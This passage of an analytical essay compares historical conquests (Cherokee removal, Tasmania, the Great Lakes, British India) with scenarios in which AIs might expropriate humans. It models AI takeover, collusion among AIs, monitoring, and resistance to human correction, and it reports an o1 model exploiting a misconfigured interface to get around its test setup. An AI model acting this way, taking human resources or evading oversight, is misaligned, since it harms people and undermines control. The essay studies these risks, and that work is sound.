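By 1815 the stronger side had also come to want land more than furs. Kades suggests that the French had more peaceful relations with Native peoples than the British did because the French mainly wanted furs, and Native hunters were by far the better trappers. British colonists farmed, and they cleared the forests where Native people hunted. A fur trader needs the trappers to stay, while a farmer who wants their land gains if they leave. Native nations therefore lost much of the demand for their work at about the time they lost their second bidder, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate.

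Events further north help to separate the effects of losing competition from those of a change in demand. In 1821 the Hudson's Bay Company merged with its main competitor and became the only large buyer of furs across much of what is now northern and western Canada. It tried to cut back on presents and credit, as a single buyer might be expected to. But it had no wish to replace trappers with farmers, and the trappers stayed on their land. Canada began making treaties for large parts of the region in 1871, when it wanted the land for settlers. The loss of competition seems to have worsened the trappers' terms of trade, while the later demand for land seems to have put their hold on it at risk.

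The Native nations of Michigan fared better than those of the southern states, though both faced the same single power. When the government pressed them to move west in the late 1830s, only 651 of about 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with money saved from payments for land they had ceded earlier. They probably escaped removal mostly because settlers wanted Michigan's colder land less than they wanted Georgia's.

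Disease did more damage to Native nations than any army. Kades reports that the first epidemics in a village usually killed at least 80 or 90 per cent of its people. The Native population of New England fell from about 70,000 in 1600 to under 12,000 by 1675. Disease weakened Native nations in every later negotiation, but it cannot explain the timing of their losses around the Great Lakes. Epidemics had reached the Illinois country by about 1680, and the middle ground lasted for more than a century after that.

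The number of settlers explains the timing better. The white population of the United States grew from under 3 million in 1780 to about 38 million in 1870. Most settlers came only to farm, but they also served as a cheap militia and carried diseases, and their crops and animals drove out the game. As Kades points out, land without game was worth much less to its Native owners. This lowered their disagreement point (what they would have if they refused to sell), so they had to accept a lower price.

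### One buyer for the land

The United States also stopped its citizens from bidding against one another. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) the Supreme Court held that only the government could acquire Native land, by purchase or by a just war. Similar rules went back to colonial times. Kades thinks their main effect was to keep the price down. In his example, there are two buyers and two tracts of land that resell for $3 an acre. The buyers pay 2 cents an acre if they don't compete and $1 if they bid against each other.

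| | Buyer 1's profit | Buyer 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both bid low | $2.98 | $2.98 |
| Only Buyer 1 bids high, and gets both tracts | $4.00 | $0 |
| Both bid high | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Each buyer does better by bidding high, whatever the other does, so a private agreement to bid low would probably fail. The court's rule removed the temptation without any policing, because anyone who bought land privately received a title that no American court would uphold and nobody would want to buy. An AI bloc could hold down what people receive in the same way, by refusing to recognise any contract a member made with them on its own.

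European governments had a similar rule among themselves. Under the discovery doctrine, the first European nation to claim a region had the sole right to deal with its inhabitants. The rule was meant to keep Europeans from fighting one another, and governments often ignored it when it didn't suit them. Still, it is a case of strong rivals agreeing on property rules that left out the weak, as critics of Assadi's argument fear AIs would do. In 1793 a group of Native nations objected, telling American commissioners that Britain could not have sold an exclusive right to buy their land because they had never given it one. They claimed the freedom to sell "whenever and to whomever we please", but this freedom was worth very little because no other buyer was willing to break the rule.

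### Treaties, battles and the army

Governments that could have seized land often bought it instead. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) explain this with a model in which settlers and Native nations with conflicting claims can fight or bargain. As The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* summarises it, the choice depends on how hard each option is. Better weapons make fighting easier for the side that has them, and clear land rights make bargaining easier because a buyer knows whom to pay. Eastern nations farmed land with boundaries that their neighbours recognised, whereas the nations of the Great Plains followed the bison and had more trouble establishing a claim.

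Kades reports Anderson and McChesney's argument that the price the government paid for land depended on what each side expected to happen in a war. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested a similar theory on the treaties and concluded that the government had used its military strength to reduce the price. For example, *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* reports that the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota in 1851 for $1.41 million, or about 6 cents an acre. At the time, the government's minimum price for public land was $1.25 an acre. The government then failed to pay the Sioux what it had promised.

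Anderson and McChesney compared the number of treaties with the number of battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and after the Civil War battles became much more common while treaties stopped. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the peaceful period earlier, at about 1830.

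Their main explanation for the change is the growth of a standing army. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on the local militia. Suppose a valley is worth 100 to the settlers, and they would be certain to win a war for it but would lose 70 in lives and harvests. They would be willing to pay up to 70 to buy the valley peacefully. If a federal army takes on 60 of those losses, the settlers will pay no more than 10 and will lobby for war if the price is higher. The country as a whole still loses 70. Army officers also have a reason to favor war, because their careers depend on it.

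The timing fits this explanation only roughly. *Reason* dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and *The American Conservative* dates it to the years after the Civil War. But Wayne had already won at Fallen Timbers with regular troops. The army also shrank for a decade after 1867, when fighting on the Plains was at its height. Over the same period, railways were crossing the Plains, bison were disappearing, and the frontier was reaching peoples with less settled land claims. Any of these could have led to more fighting.

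Even so, the pattern is useful here because the number of rival powers had changed little. The United States faced no serious rival for most of this land after 1815, yet it still mainly made treaties for some decades. The later shift to war must have had other causes, and cheaper force is a plausible one. An AI that fought with machines and lost little when they were destroyed would have even less reason to pay for peace than settlers backed by an army.

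The large number of treaties also doesn't show that Native nations dealt freely. Kades rejects the choice between raid and trade because American negotiators mixed purchases with bribes, bluffs and threats. In his example, avoiding war creates gains of 10. If neither side compromises, they fight, and the United States ends up with 2 and the Native side with nothing. If only the Native side compromises, it gets 1 and the Americans get 9, while if only the Americans compromise, they get 3 and the Native side gets 7. American negotiators had more practice in pushing for the 9 to 1 split. William Henry Harrison concluded 13 treaties between 1803 and 1815, while a leading chief might negotiate two or three in his life.

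### Was removing the Cherokees rational?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, is among those who cite conquest as a warning about AI. In the conversation with Assadi, Filan describes the argument that advanced societies have sometimes met less advanced ones, killed them and taken their belongings, so property may not be safe from a much more capable party. Assadi replies that genocide and the seizure of everything were rare even in conquests and often harmed the conqueror. Filan doubts that this is much comfort, saying that conquerors often enslaved people and took part of what others owned. Assadi answers that even the Romans didn't usually go that far, and that they left most of the land in Gaul with its owners.

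The removal of the Cherokees from the south-eastern United States is the hardest American case for Assadi. As he tells it, President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native nations to take up intensive farming so that they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest. The Cherokees did so and adopted a constitution modelled on the American one. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and the discovery of gold brought more. In 1830, under President Andrew Jackson, Congress passed the Indian Removal Act. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but this did not stop the removal. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty giving up the land, against the wishes of the nation's government. In 1838 the army rounded up most of those who remained, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 people are thought to have died in the removal.

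Assadi calls the removal of the Cherokees irrational as well as wrong. He blames Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out. He argues that the United States taught nations further west not to trust it by breaking its promises to the Cherokees, and that this distrust led to later wars. The argument is reasonable, but he doesn't estimate how much those wars cost or how many of them removal caused. Treaties still outnumbered battles in the 1830s, so the loss of trust didn't end negotiation at once, although in several of those treaties nations agreed under pressure to leave their land.

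Removal could also have hurt the country while benefiting the people who pushed for it. Georgians got farmland and gold, while soldiers and taxpayers elsewhere bore most of the later burden. Assadi's AIs refrain from robbery because it would harm the economy they share. But a few AIs might rob humans anyway, as the Georgians robbed the people they removed, if they could keep the proceeds and leave the other AIs to deal with the damage.

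Filan worries that one such theft could set off others by giving the remaining AIs less reason to hold back. He imagines that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking some human property. If a hundred AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 39 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for ten AIs. Having more AIs therefore means more potential thieves as well as more potential defenders. Assadi suggests that AIs would police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers, but Filan points out that the offenders in the Cherokee case included the president.

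Jefferson's policy is hardly reassuring either. Assadi describes the land sales Jefferson had in mind as partly coerced, and thinks the policy was economically rational. If the United States had followed it faithfully, the Cherokees would have kept their farms but lost about nine-tenths of their land. They might have been better off than before, as Assadi says, but the example shows that a self-interested power can stop far short of total expropriation and still take most of what a people owns.

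### Tasmania

Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything was rational for the conqueror. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population lost many of its tools and skills. British colonists arrived in 1803 and soon wanted the island's grassland for sheep. Fighting peaked in the late 1820s. The government then moved most of the surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians to Flinders Island, where many died. Fewer than fifty were still living under its control in 1847. Descendants of Tasmanian women and European seal hunters survive today.

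Assadi says that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no government to negotiate with. That seems too strong, since a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded many of the survivors to leave by talking to them. The Tasmanians lacked a way to get better terms from the colonists. They had no other empire to turn to, and the colonists did not need them for anything, since convicts from Britain already supplied cheap labour.

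In his conversation with Filan, Assadi names two differences from the situation with AI. The gap between the two sides was enormous, and they had never shared a property system. Filan expects the gap between AIs and people to become that large eventually. Assadi grants this but thinks that by then the two will have shared a property system for a long time. The case of the Cherokees partly tests this claim. They had been making treaties with the United States since 1785 and had argued their case in the Supreme Court, yet they lost their land when it became valuable enough. But they were never fully part of the system, since they were not citizens and Georgia did not let them testify against whites. Assadi could fairly say he wants to avoid this kind of separation.

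### Conquerors who taxed

In other places a single power left much of the existing property alone. After conquering Mexico, the Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles, and the city of Tlaxcala, which had helped them, kept some of its lands. According to Assadi, people already obeyed these rulers, so keeping them in place made the country easier to run.

British India is a longer test. Between 1848 and 1856 the East India Company annexed several states whose princes it had promised to respect. A major rebellion followed in 1857, and in 1858 the British Crown promised to take no more territory from the princes. It largely kept that promise for almost ninety years. At independence in 1947 more than 500 princely states still covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent. The ruler of Hyderabad, one of Assadi's examples, lost his state to independent India in 1948.

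No rival power was ready to enforce Britain's 1858 promise to the Indian princes. But the British had seen that annexation could provoke rebellion, and they relied on Indian soldiers, taxes and officials to govern a population far larger than their own. The bargain mainly protected the princes, whose subjects paid them taxes and had little say in it. The case shows how a dominant power might secure the property of a few useful people while doing little for everyone else.

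The Mongols nearly made a different decision in north China. Assadi tells Filan that some of them wanted to kill the inhabitants and turn the country into pasture. Around 1230 an adviser named Yelü Chucai argued that they would gain more by letting people work and taxing them, and the Mongols agreed. This is the reasoning of Olson's settled bandit. But the agreement came after almost twenty years of war had already killed or driven away a large part of the population. The argument also worked only because farmers produced more of what the Mongols wanted than horses would have on the same land.

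### Governors and settlers

The table compares the cases. Its second column shows how many strong outside powers were competing for each people or its land.

| People and period | Competing powers | What the stronger side mainly wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes nations before 1760 | 2 | Furs and allies | Kept most of their land, received gifts |
| Great Lakes nations, 1763–1766 | 1 | Furs and a quiet frontier | Fought and regained the gifts |
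| Ohio nations, 1783–1795 | 2 | Land (United States), allies (Britain) | Lost most of Ohio when British help failed |
| Northern trappers, 1821–1870 | 1 | Furs | Fewer gifts, kept their land |
| Cherokees, 1830–1839 | 1 | Land and gold | Lost their land |
| Tasmanians, 1803–1847 | 1 | Pasture | Lost their land, few survived |
| Indian princes, 1858–1947 | 1 | Taxes, soldiers and order | Kept their states |
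| North China from about 1230 | 1 | Taxes | Survived as taxpayers |

In these eight cases, what the stronger side wanted predicts the outcome better than the number of powers does. Eight cases cannot settle the question, especially since several were picked by people making an argument. But they are evidence against the ideas that a single power always takes everything and that a rival is enough to prevent it.

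Conquerors who taxed the people they ruled were usually too few to replace them. A few thousand British officials could not farm Bengal, and the Mongols could not farm north China. But American settlers and the colonists of Tasmania filled the land with their own families and animals. AIs would be more like these settlers, since they could copy themselves and build machines far faster than any settler population has grown. The rarity of total expropriation in history is therefore weaker evidence that humans would be safe than Assadi suggests, because most conquerors needed local people to do the work.

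Other differences are more encouraging. Settlers needed the same fertile land as the people they displaced, whereas AIs would not need to grow food. Humans would also not lose most of their population to disease at the outset. They are building the AIs themselves, which no conquered people did with its conquerors, and they start out owning nearly everything.

Both sides in all these cases were also human, which affected the outcomes in ways that are hard to isolate. Some colonists opposed removal because they thought it cruel, and others supported it out of hatred. Intermarriage, as around the Great Lakes, gave some people on the stronger side relatives on the weaker one. An AI that felt neither hatred nor pity would have no wish to harm people for the sake of it, but it would also have no pity to restrain it when their land became useful.

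## Reasons to leave humans well off that do not depend on trade

An AI that felt no pity and wanted nothing from people might still spare them because doing so would take few resources. An AI might also spare people because it cared about them slightly, had promised to look after them, or suspected that something stronger was watching it. Each of these reasons could apply to one dominant AI or to many competing ones, but not equally well.

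### A tiny share of a vast economy

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024), Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not leave Earth alone just because the rest of the solar system offers so much more, as some people expect. He imagines one that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth fills about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy the AI collects by less than one part in two billion. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he wouldn't miss it. You couldn't get the money by selling him a cookie either, even if he valued the cookie at more than $77, because he could buy one for less elsewhere.

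The fraction depends on the engineering. If the collectors could not move out of the way, they would have to leave a gap along Earth's whole orbit and would lose about one part in 23,000 of the Sun's output. But the argument doesn't depend on the size of the fraction. An AI with no interest in people would lose something by sparing them and gain nothing. An AI that wanted to keep them alive wouldn't need a large solar system, because human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

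Yudkowsky assumes that at least one AI would use all the sunlight. His simplest reason is that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would regard it as a failure and build another. He also thinks training AIs on harder problems makes them more persistent. When OpenAI tested whether its o1 model could break into a program, the program failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the secret text the model was supposed to find.

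That example shows persistence at a task, which is different from wanting unlimited resources. A persistent AI could still stop when it had finished. But if there are many AIs, people are safe only if all of them stop, or if those that stop restrain the rest. If each AI independently had a 90 per cent chance of having a goal it could finish, the chance that ten AIs all had such goals would be about 35 per cent. With a single dominant AI, the chance would remain 90 per cent, provided it kept others from being built.

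Matthew Barnett argues in the comments on his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that as humans become less important to the economy, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will have less reason to. He compares humans in that position to hunter-gatherers, whom few people today have any reason to fight because they don't control governments or stand in anyone's way. If hunter-gatherers ran the major governments, people who disliked their policies might have reason to oppose them.

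Barnett's argument removes one motive for harming people, that they are an obstacle, but not the motive in Yudkowsky's argument, that AIs could use the resources people use. The Tasmanians, for example, had no power over Britain but still lost their land. Barnett anticipates this objection, noting that people who have nothing against wild animals still kill them by clearing forests. He thinks AIs would treat people better than people treat wild animals because people can negotiate and organise, because AIs might protect weaker agents in case they became weak themselves, and because people might enhance their abilities or upload their minds.

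An AI could accommodate people more easily because they can negotiate, but it would still need a reason to do so. Uploaded people would need computers that the AI could use for something else. The fear of becoming weak is the same fear of being next that Assadi relies on, and only AIs that expect stronger ones to replace them would have it.

A critic in the same discussion argues that AIs with no concern for people could all gain by agreeing to kill them and divide their property. The AIs might bargain instead, but their offers would get worse as people became less able to resist, until the best offer was a painless death. Barnett replies that even if AIs extorted people, economic growth would leave people better off than if AIs had never existed, though he acknowledges that he hasn't fully defended this claim. That claim holds only if people keep some of the growth, and an AI that didn't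 need or care about them would have no reason to let them.

### How much care would be enough

Mohseni calculates how much an AI would have to care about people to leave them as well off as they were before AI. He describes the AI's payoff as a weighted average of its own output and human welfare. The weight on human welfare, α, runs from 0 (no care) to 1 (care about nothing else).

Take an AI that is fully independent of humans (θ = 1). If people have a share *x* of all resources, the AI gives up κ*x* of its own output, where κ is its output per unit of resources. This loss has a weight of 1 − α in its payoff, while the welfare that people get from their share has a weight of α. People again need a share *x*ₕ to reach their pre-AI welfare, *b*ₕ. The AI does at least as well with people at that level as with no people at all only if α*b*ₕ ≥ (1 − α)κ*x*ₕ, which means

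α ≥ κ*x*ₕ/(κ*x*ₕ + *b*ₕ).

Giving people more than *x*ₕ doesn't lower the requirement, because each extra unit of resources helps them less. The bound holds however the two sides bargain. An AI that could set the terms alone would need to care somewhat more, because it would stop giving once another unit did more for its own goal than for people. The table continues the earlier example, in which *x*ₕ is 0.2 and *b*ₕ is 0.63.

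| Capability (κ) | Least weight on human welfare under any bargain | Least weight if the AI sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

An AI that kept the same weight would therefore become less generous as it became more capable. With α = 0.9, it would give people 30 per cent of resources at κ = 10, 16 per cent at κ = 20, and nothing once κ reached 45. It would care about people as much as before, but each unit of resources could do much more for its own goal.

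This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. The premise is that as the AI's capability grows, the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value people would get from that unit. An AI that wanted a fixed number of paperclips would not satisfy the premise, and neither would an AI that made human resources more productive as fast as it improved its own. About 42 per cent of the parameter combinations he tested required a weight of at least 0.9 with the premise, and none did without it.

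The numbers in the table also depend on the units. If we count paperclips in tens instead of singly, κ falls from 100 to 10 and the required weight falls from 0.97 to 0.76, although the AI behaves the same way. So a weight of 0.97 doesn't mean that an AI is "97 per cent aligned". Under the premise, though, the required weight approaches 1 in any fixed units.

How little people need matters much more if an AI cares about them a little than if it doesn't care at all. Suppose people needed only the share of resources in Yudkowsky's example, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The minimum weight would be less than one ten-millionth at κ = 100, and only 0.42 even if κ were a billion. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he agrees that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. He doubts that developers know how to make an AI want to leave people that share.

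The AI would also have to care about human welfare itself. Mohseni considers an AI that instead cares about a measurable stand-in, such as how satisfied people say they are. If only half of the measure reflects real welfare and the rest is fixed, an AI that puts a weight of 0.9 on the measure behaves like one that puts a weight of 0.82 on welfare itself.

People may also want to be able to correct the AI, and even an AI with a bounded goal must care about them to some degree to accept this. Suppose that full human control carries a 50 per cent chance that people will change the AI's goal, and that control makes up a quarter of what people value. If the AI sets the terms and fully expects to reach its goal, it will accept their control only if it places a weight of at least 0.67 on what people value. If the chance of correction is 10 per cent, a weight of 0.29 is enough. Better oversight therefore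 requires an AI that cares more about people, because the AI has more to lose by accepting their control.

### Care among rivals

If there are many AIs, at least some might care about humans. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this to argue that several superintelligences would be safer than one. Suppose each AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If a single AI comes to dominate, there is a 90 per cent chance that it won't share them. If there are many, about a tenth of them will. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could be casualties of long wars between AIs, but on balance they prefer many AIs to one.

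Their argument assumes that the caring AIs would remain a tenth of the total and keep helping people. Mohseni gives two reasons to doubt this. The first is that human welfare is a public good among AIs that care about it. If one AI gives resources to people, every other AI that cares gets what it wanted without giving anything itself. In equilibrium, an AI gives something only if all the AIs that care more give everything they have.

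Suppose two AIs each control half of all resources and have a capability of 10. One puts a weight of 0.9 on human welfare and the other 0.8. The more caring AI would give people 30 per cent of resources if it controlled everything, and the other would give them 14 per cent. When both AIs are present, the more caring one still gives people 30 per cent of all resources, but the other gives nothing because people already have more than it would have given them. The more caring AI is left with 20 per cent of all resources and its rival with 50 per cent.

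If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the more caring one's share of resources shrinks. Once that share falls below 30 per cent, the more caring AI gives away everything, and people's share shrinks with its own. The decline stops at 14 per cent, when the less caring AI starts to contribute. By then human welfare has fallen from 0.78 to 0.50, below the pre-AI level of 0.63. A lone AI with a weight of 0.9 would have kept people at 0.78. Rivals that could make binding agreements might avoid the decline by each contributing, much as people fund public services through taxes.

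Mohseni's other reason applies even if the rivals don't care at all. AIs that give resources to people grow more slowly than AIs that keep everything. Suppose caring AIs start with 10 per cent of all AI wealth and leave people 20 per cent of what they control. If every AI's wealth grows each year by 10 per cent of what it keeps, the caring AIs grow by 8 per cent a year and the others by 10 per cent. The caring AIs' share of AI wealth falls to about 5 per cent after 38 years and to less than 2 per cent after a century.

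Punishing the AIs that keep everything could prevent this. Let *x*ₐ be the share that caring AIs leave to people, *q* the chance that monitors detect an AI that leaves nothing, and σ the fraction of its resources that it then loses. Caring AIs hold their ground if

σ*q* ≥ *x*ₐ.

Suppose caring AIs give up 20 per cent of their resources, and uncaring AIs lose half of theirs if detected. If monitors detect half of the uncaring AIs, the expected penalty is 25 per cent, which is enough to stop them from spreading. If monitors detect only 30 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 15 per cent and uncaring AIs spread. The penalty could be a fine, but developers could also retire uncaring AIs, or customers could leave them.

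Other AIs might be the only monitors able to keep up, but uncaring AIs would have no reason to report one another. Mohseni supposes that the chance of detection falls in proportion as uncaring AIs spread. In the example with an expected penalty of 25 per cent, they then die out if they hold less than 20 per cent of resources and take over if they hold more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's 90 per cent would be far beyond this tipping point. Even if caring AIs at first caught every offender and took everything it had, the tipping point would rise only to 80 per cent.

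But these results depend on how much caring AIs give up. If they left people 1 per cent of resources instead of 20, the same 25 per cent penalty would put the tipping point at 96 per cent, and caring AIs that started with a tenth of AI wealth would win. If they gave up only the sunlight that falls on Earth, they would grow almost as fast as their rivals. Competition between AIs therefore threatens generous help for humans much more than humans' bare survival, as long as no uncaring AI takes by force what the others have set aside.

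A single dominant AI has no rivals that could leave it to support humans alone or outgrow it. It would have to stop its own copies from gradually keeping more for themselves, but a singleton, as Bostrom defines it, has the power to do that. However, it might not care about humans. On Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's figures, that is nine times as likely as it caring, and there would be no other AI to make up for it.

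### Promises made while humans still have leverage

People could ask AIs to promise them good terms while AIs still needed them, instead of hoping that AIs would care. But the AIs would have to keep that promise after people had lost the leverage that won it. As described earlier, people who foresee this problem may halt an AI's development even when both sides could have gained from continuing.

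People could be more likely to halt an AI's development wastefully if the AI cared moderately about them. In one of Mohseni's examples, the AI's capability grows from 2 to 100, and he varies how independent it becomes and how much bargaining power it gains. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, they halt its development wastefully in 65 per cent of cases. If it gives human welfare a weight of 0.8, they do so in 86 per cent, because it already treats them very well at the start and they have more to lose from its later terms. The figure falls to 43 per cent at a weight of 0.99, and to zero once the weight reaches 0.998.

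A binding promise would remove the problem without so much care. Suppose the AI promises people 20 per cent of all resources. The device that enforces the promise must make the AI expect to lose at least that much if it takes the resources back. A deposit of computers worth half of the AI's present output might be enough at first, but would be worth only 1 per cent of output if output grew fiftyfold. The device must also work even if the AI looks for ways round it that its designers never imagined. People and the AI would have to bargain over the device, so people would get a better one by building it early.

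With many competing AIs, promises would have to bind every AI that might become powerful, because a promise from today's leader is worth little if another AI overtakes it. A single AI on its way to dominance could make one promise that covered everything, but once it was dominant, nobody outside it could enforce that promise. Mohseni concludes that enforcement must come from either another AI, which would itself have to care about people, or a constraint inside the AI that made the promise. He counts an internal constraint as a form of alignment.

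An internal constraint could still be easier to build than care for human welfare in general, because "leave this territory alone" is simpler to define than "help people live well". But people would have to verify that the constraint would last through every later change to the AI's design, and anyone who could verify that might also know enough to build an AI that cared about human welfare.

### Unseen powers and distant traders

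A dominant AI with no visible equals might still behave well in case it was being tested. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) proposes giving it a reason to do so. If people build a safe superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they should run many convincing simulations of civilisations about to build advanced AI. An AI that takes over in a simulation but leaves its humans alive and free would receive ten planets in the real universe, while one that harms them would get at most a computer to run on.

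An AI that takes over our world could not be sure it was outside such a simulation. Suppose it cares only about how many real planets it ends up with, and assigns probability *p* to being in a simulation of this kind. Sparing people gains it ten planets if it is simulated and loses it one if it is not, so it does better to spare them when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which is true for any *p* above about 9 per cent. *Alignment by default* adds that because the AI gives up so little by sparing people, a very small probability of being simulated could be enough.

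The weakness of this argument is that one can just as easily imagine simulators with the opposite demands. They might reward the AI for killing everyone, for filling the universe with gold obelisks, or for pursuing its own goals as efficiently as possible. Suppose the AI gives a 20 per cent probability to Matolcsi's simulators. If it also gives more than about 13 per cent to simulators who would give it ten planets for exterminating people, it does better to take Earth. If the two kinds are equally likely, they cancel out, and sparing people only means giving up Earth in the real world. Very small probabilities make the problem worse, because it is hard to judge whether a merciful simulator with a one-in-a-million chance of existing is more likely than a cruel one.

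Matolcsi lists this among the ways his proposal could fail, but thinks it unlikely. He thinks the descendants of a civilisation like ours would have more reason than most to simulate this moment in its history, and that his own essay is evidence that some of them would reward mercy. That is a reasonable argument for giving those descendants extra weight, but how much is a guess, and an AI that had taken over might think its own successors were more likely to run such simulations.

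The AI would also have to commit permanently to sparing people before it could find out whether its world was real. Otherwise it could be careful at first and take Earth once it was confident nobody was watching. Matolcsi admits that the AI could lose more than Earth by waiting. If protecting people slowed its expansion by a year, distant galaxies would move out of reach or other civilisations might claim them. He estimates the loss at no more than one hundred-millionth of what the AI could have reached, and suggests offering it enough to make up for the loss.

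Matolcsi considers the proposal equivalent to a trade between distant parties that never communicate. In the worlds where people succeed, they give planets to simulated AIs, and in the worlds where people fail, AIs spare Earth. The researcher Nate Soares, whose objections Matolcsi discusses, doubts that the successful worlds would have enough resources for this. If success needed 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds, only about one world in 4 × 10²² would succeed, and the survivors could hardly secure a single star for the others. Soares also objects that they would have to guess each AI's goals. Matolcsi answers that the relevant figure is the success rate of civilisations similar to ours, which could be far higher than our own chance of success from our present position. He adds that the simulators could observe each AI's goals instead of guessing them.

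The watchers could also be non-human. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that powers elsewhere in the universe may have established norms, and that it may be prudent to build a superintelligence that follows them. *What can we say about the cosmic host* questions whether we can assume that such beings would be rational. Even if they exist and are rational, their norms might not protect humans in particular. Bostrom warns that it may be unwise to focus only on the welfare of humans and other life on Earth.

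Fear of unseen powers could in principle restrain one AI as well as many. In *Why ASIs Might Self-Align*, darayat claims that this fear is a stronger restraint when there are many AIs, because each would also have to wonder whether a rival proposing a joint attack was part of a test. That might make AIs slower to conspire, but each would still have to guess whether the test rewarded protecting people or joining the attack.
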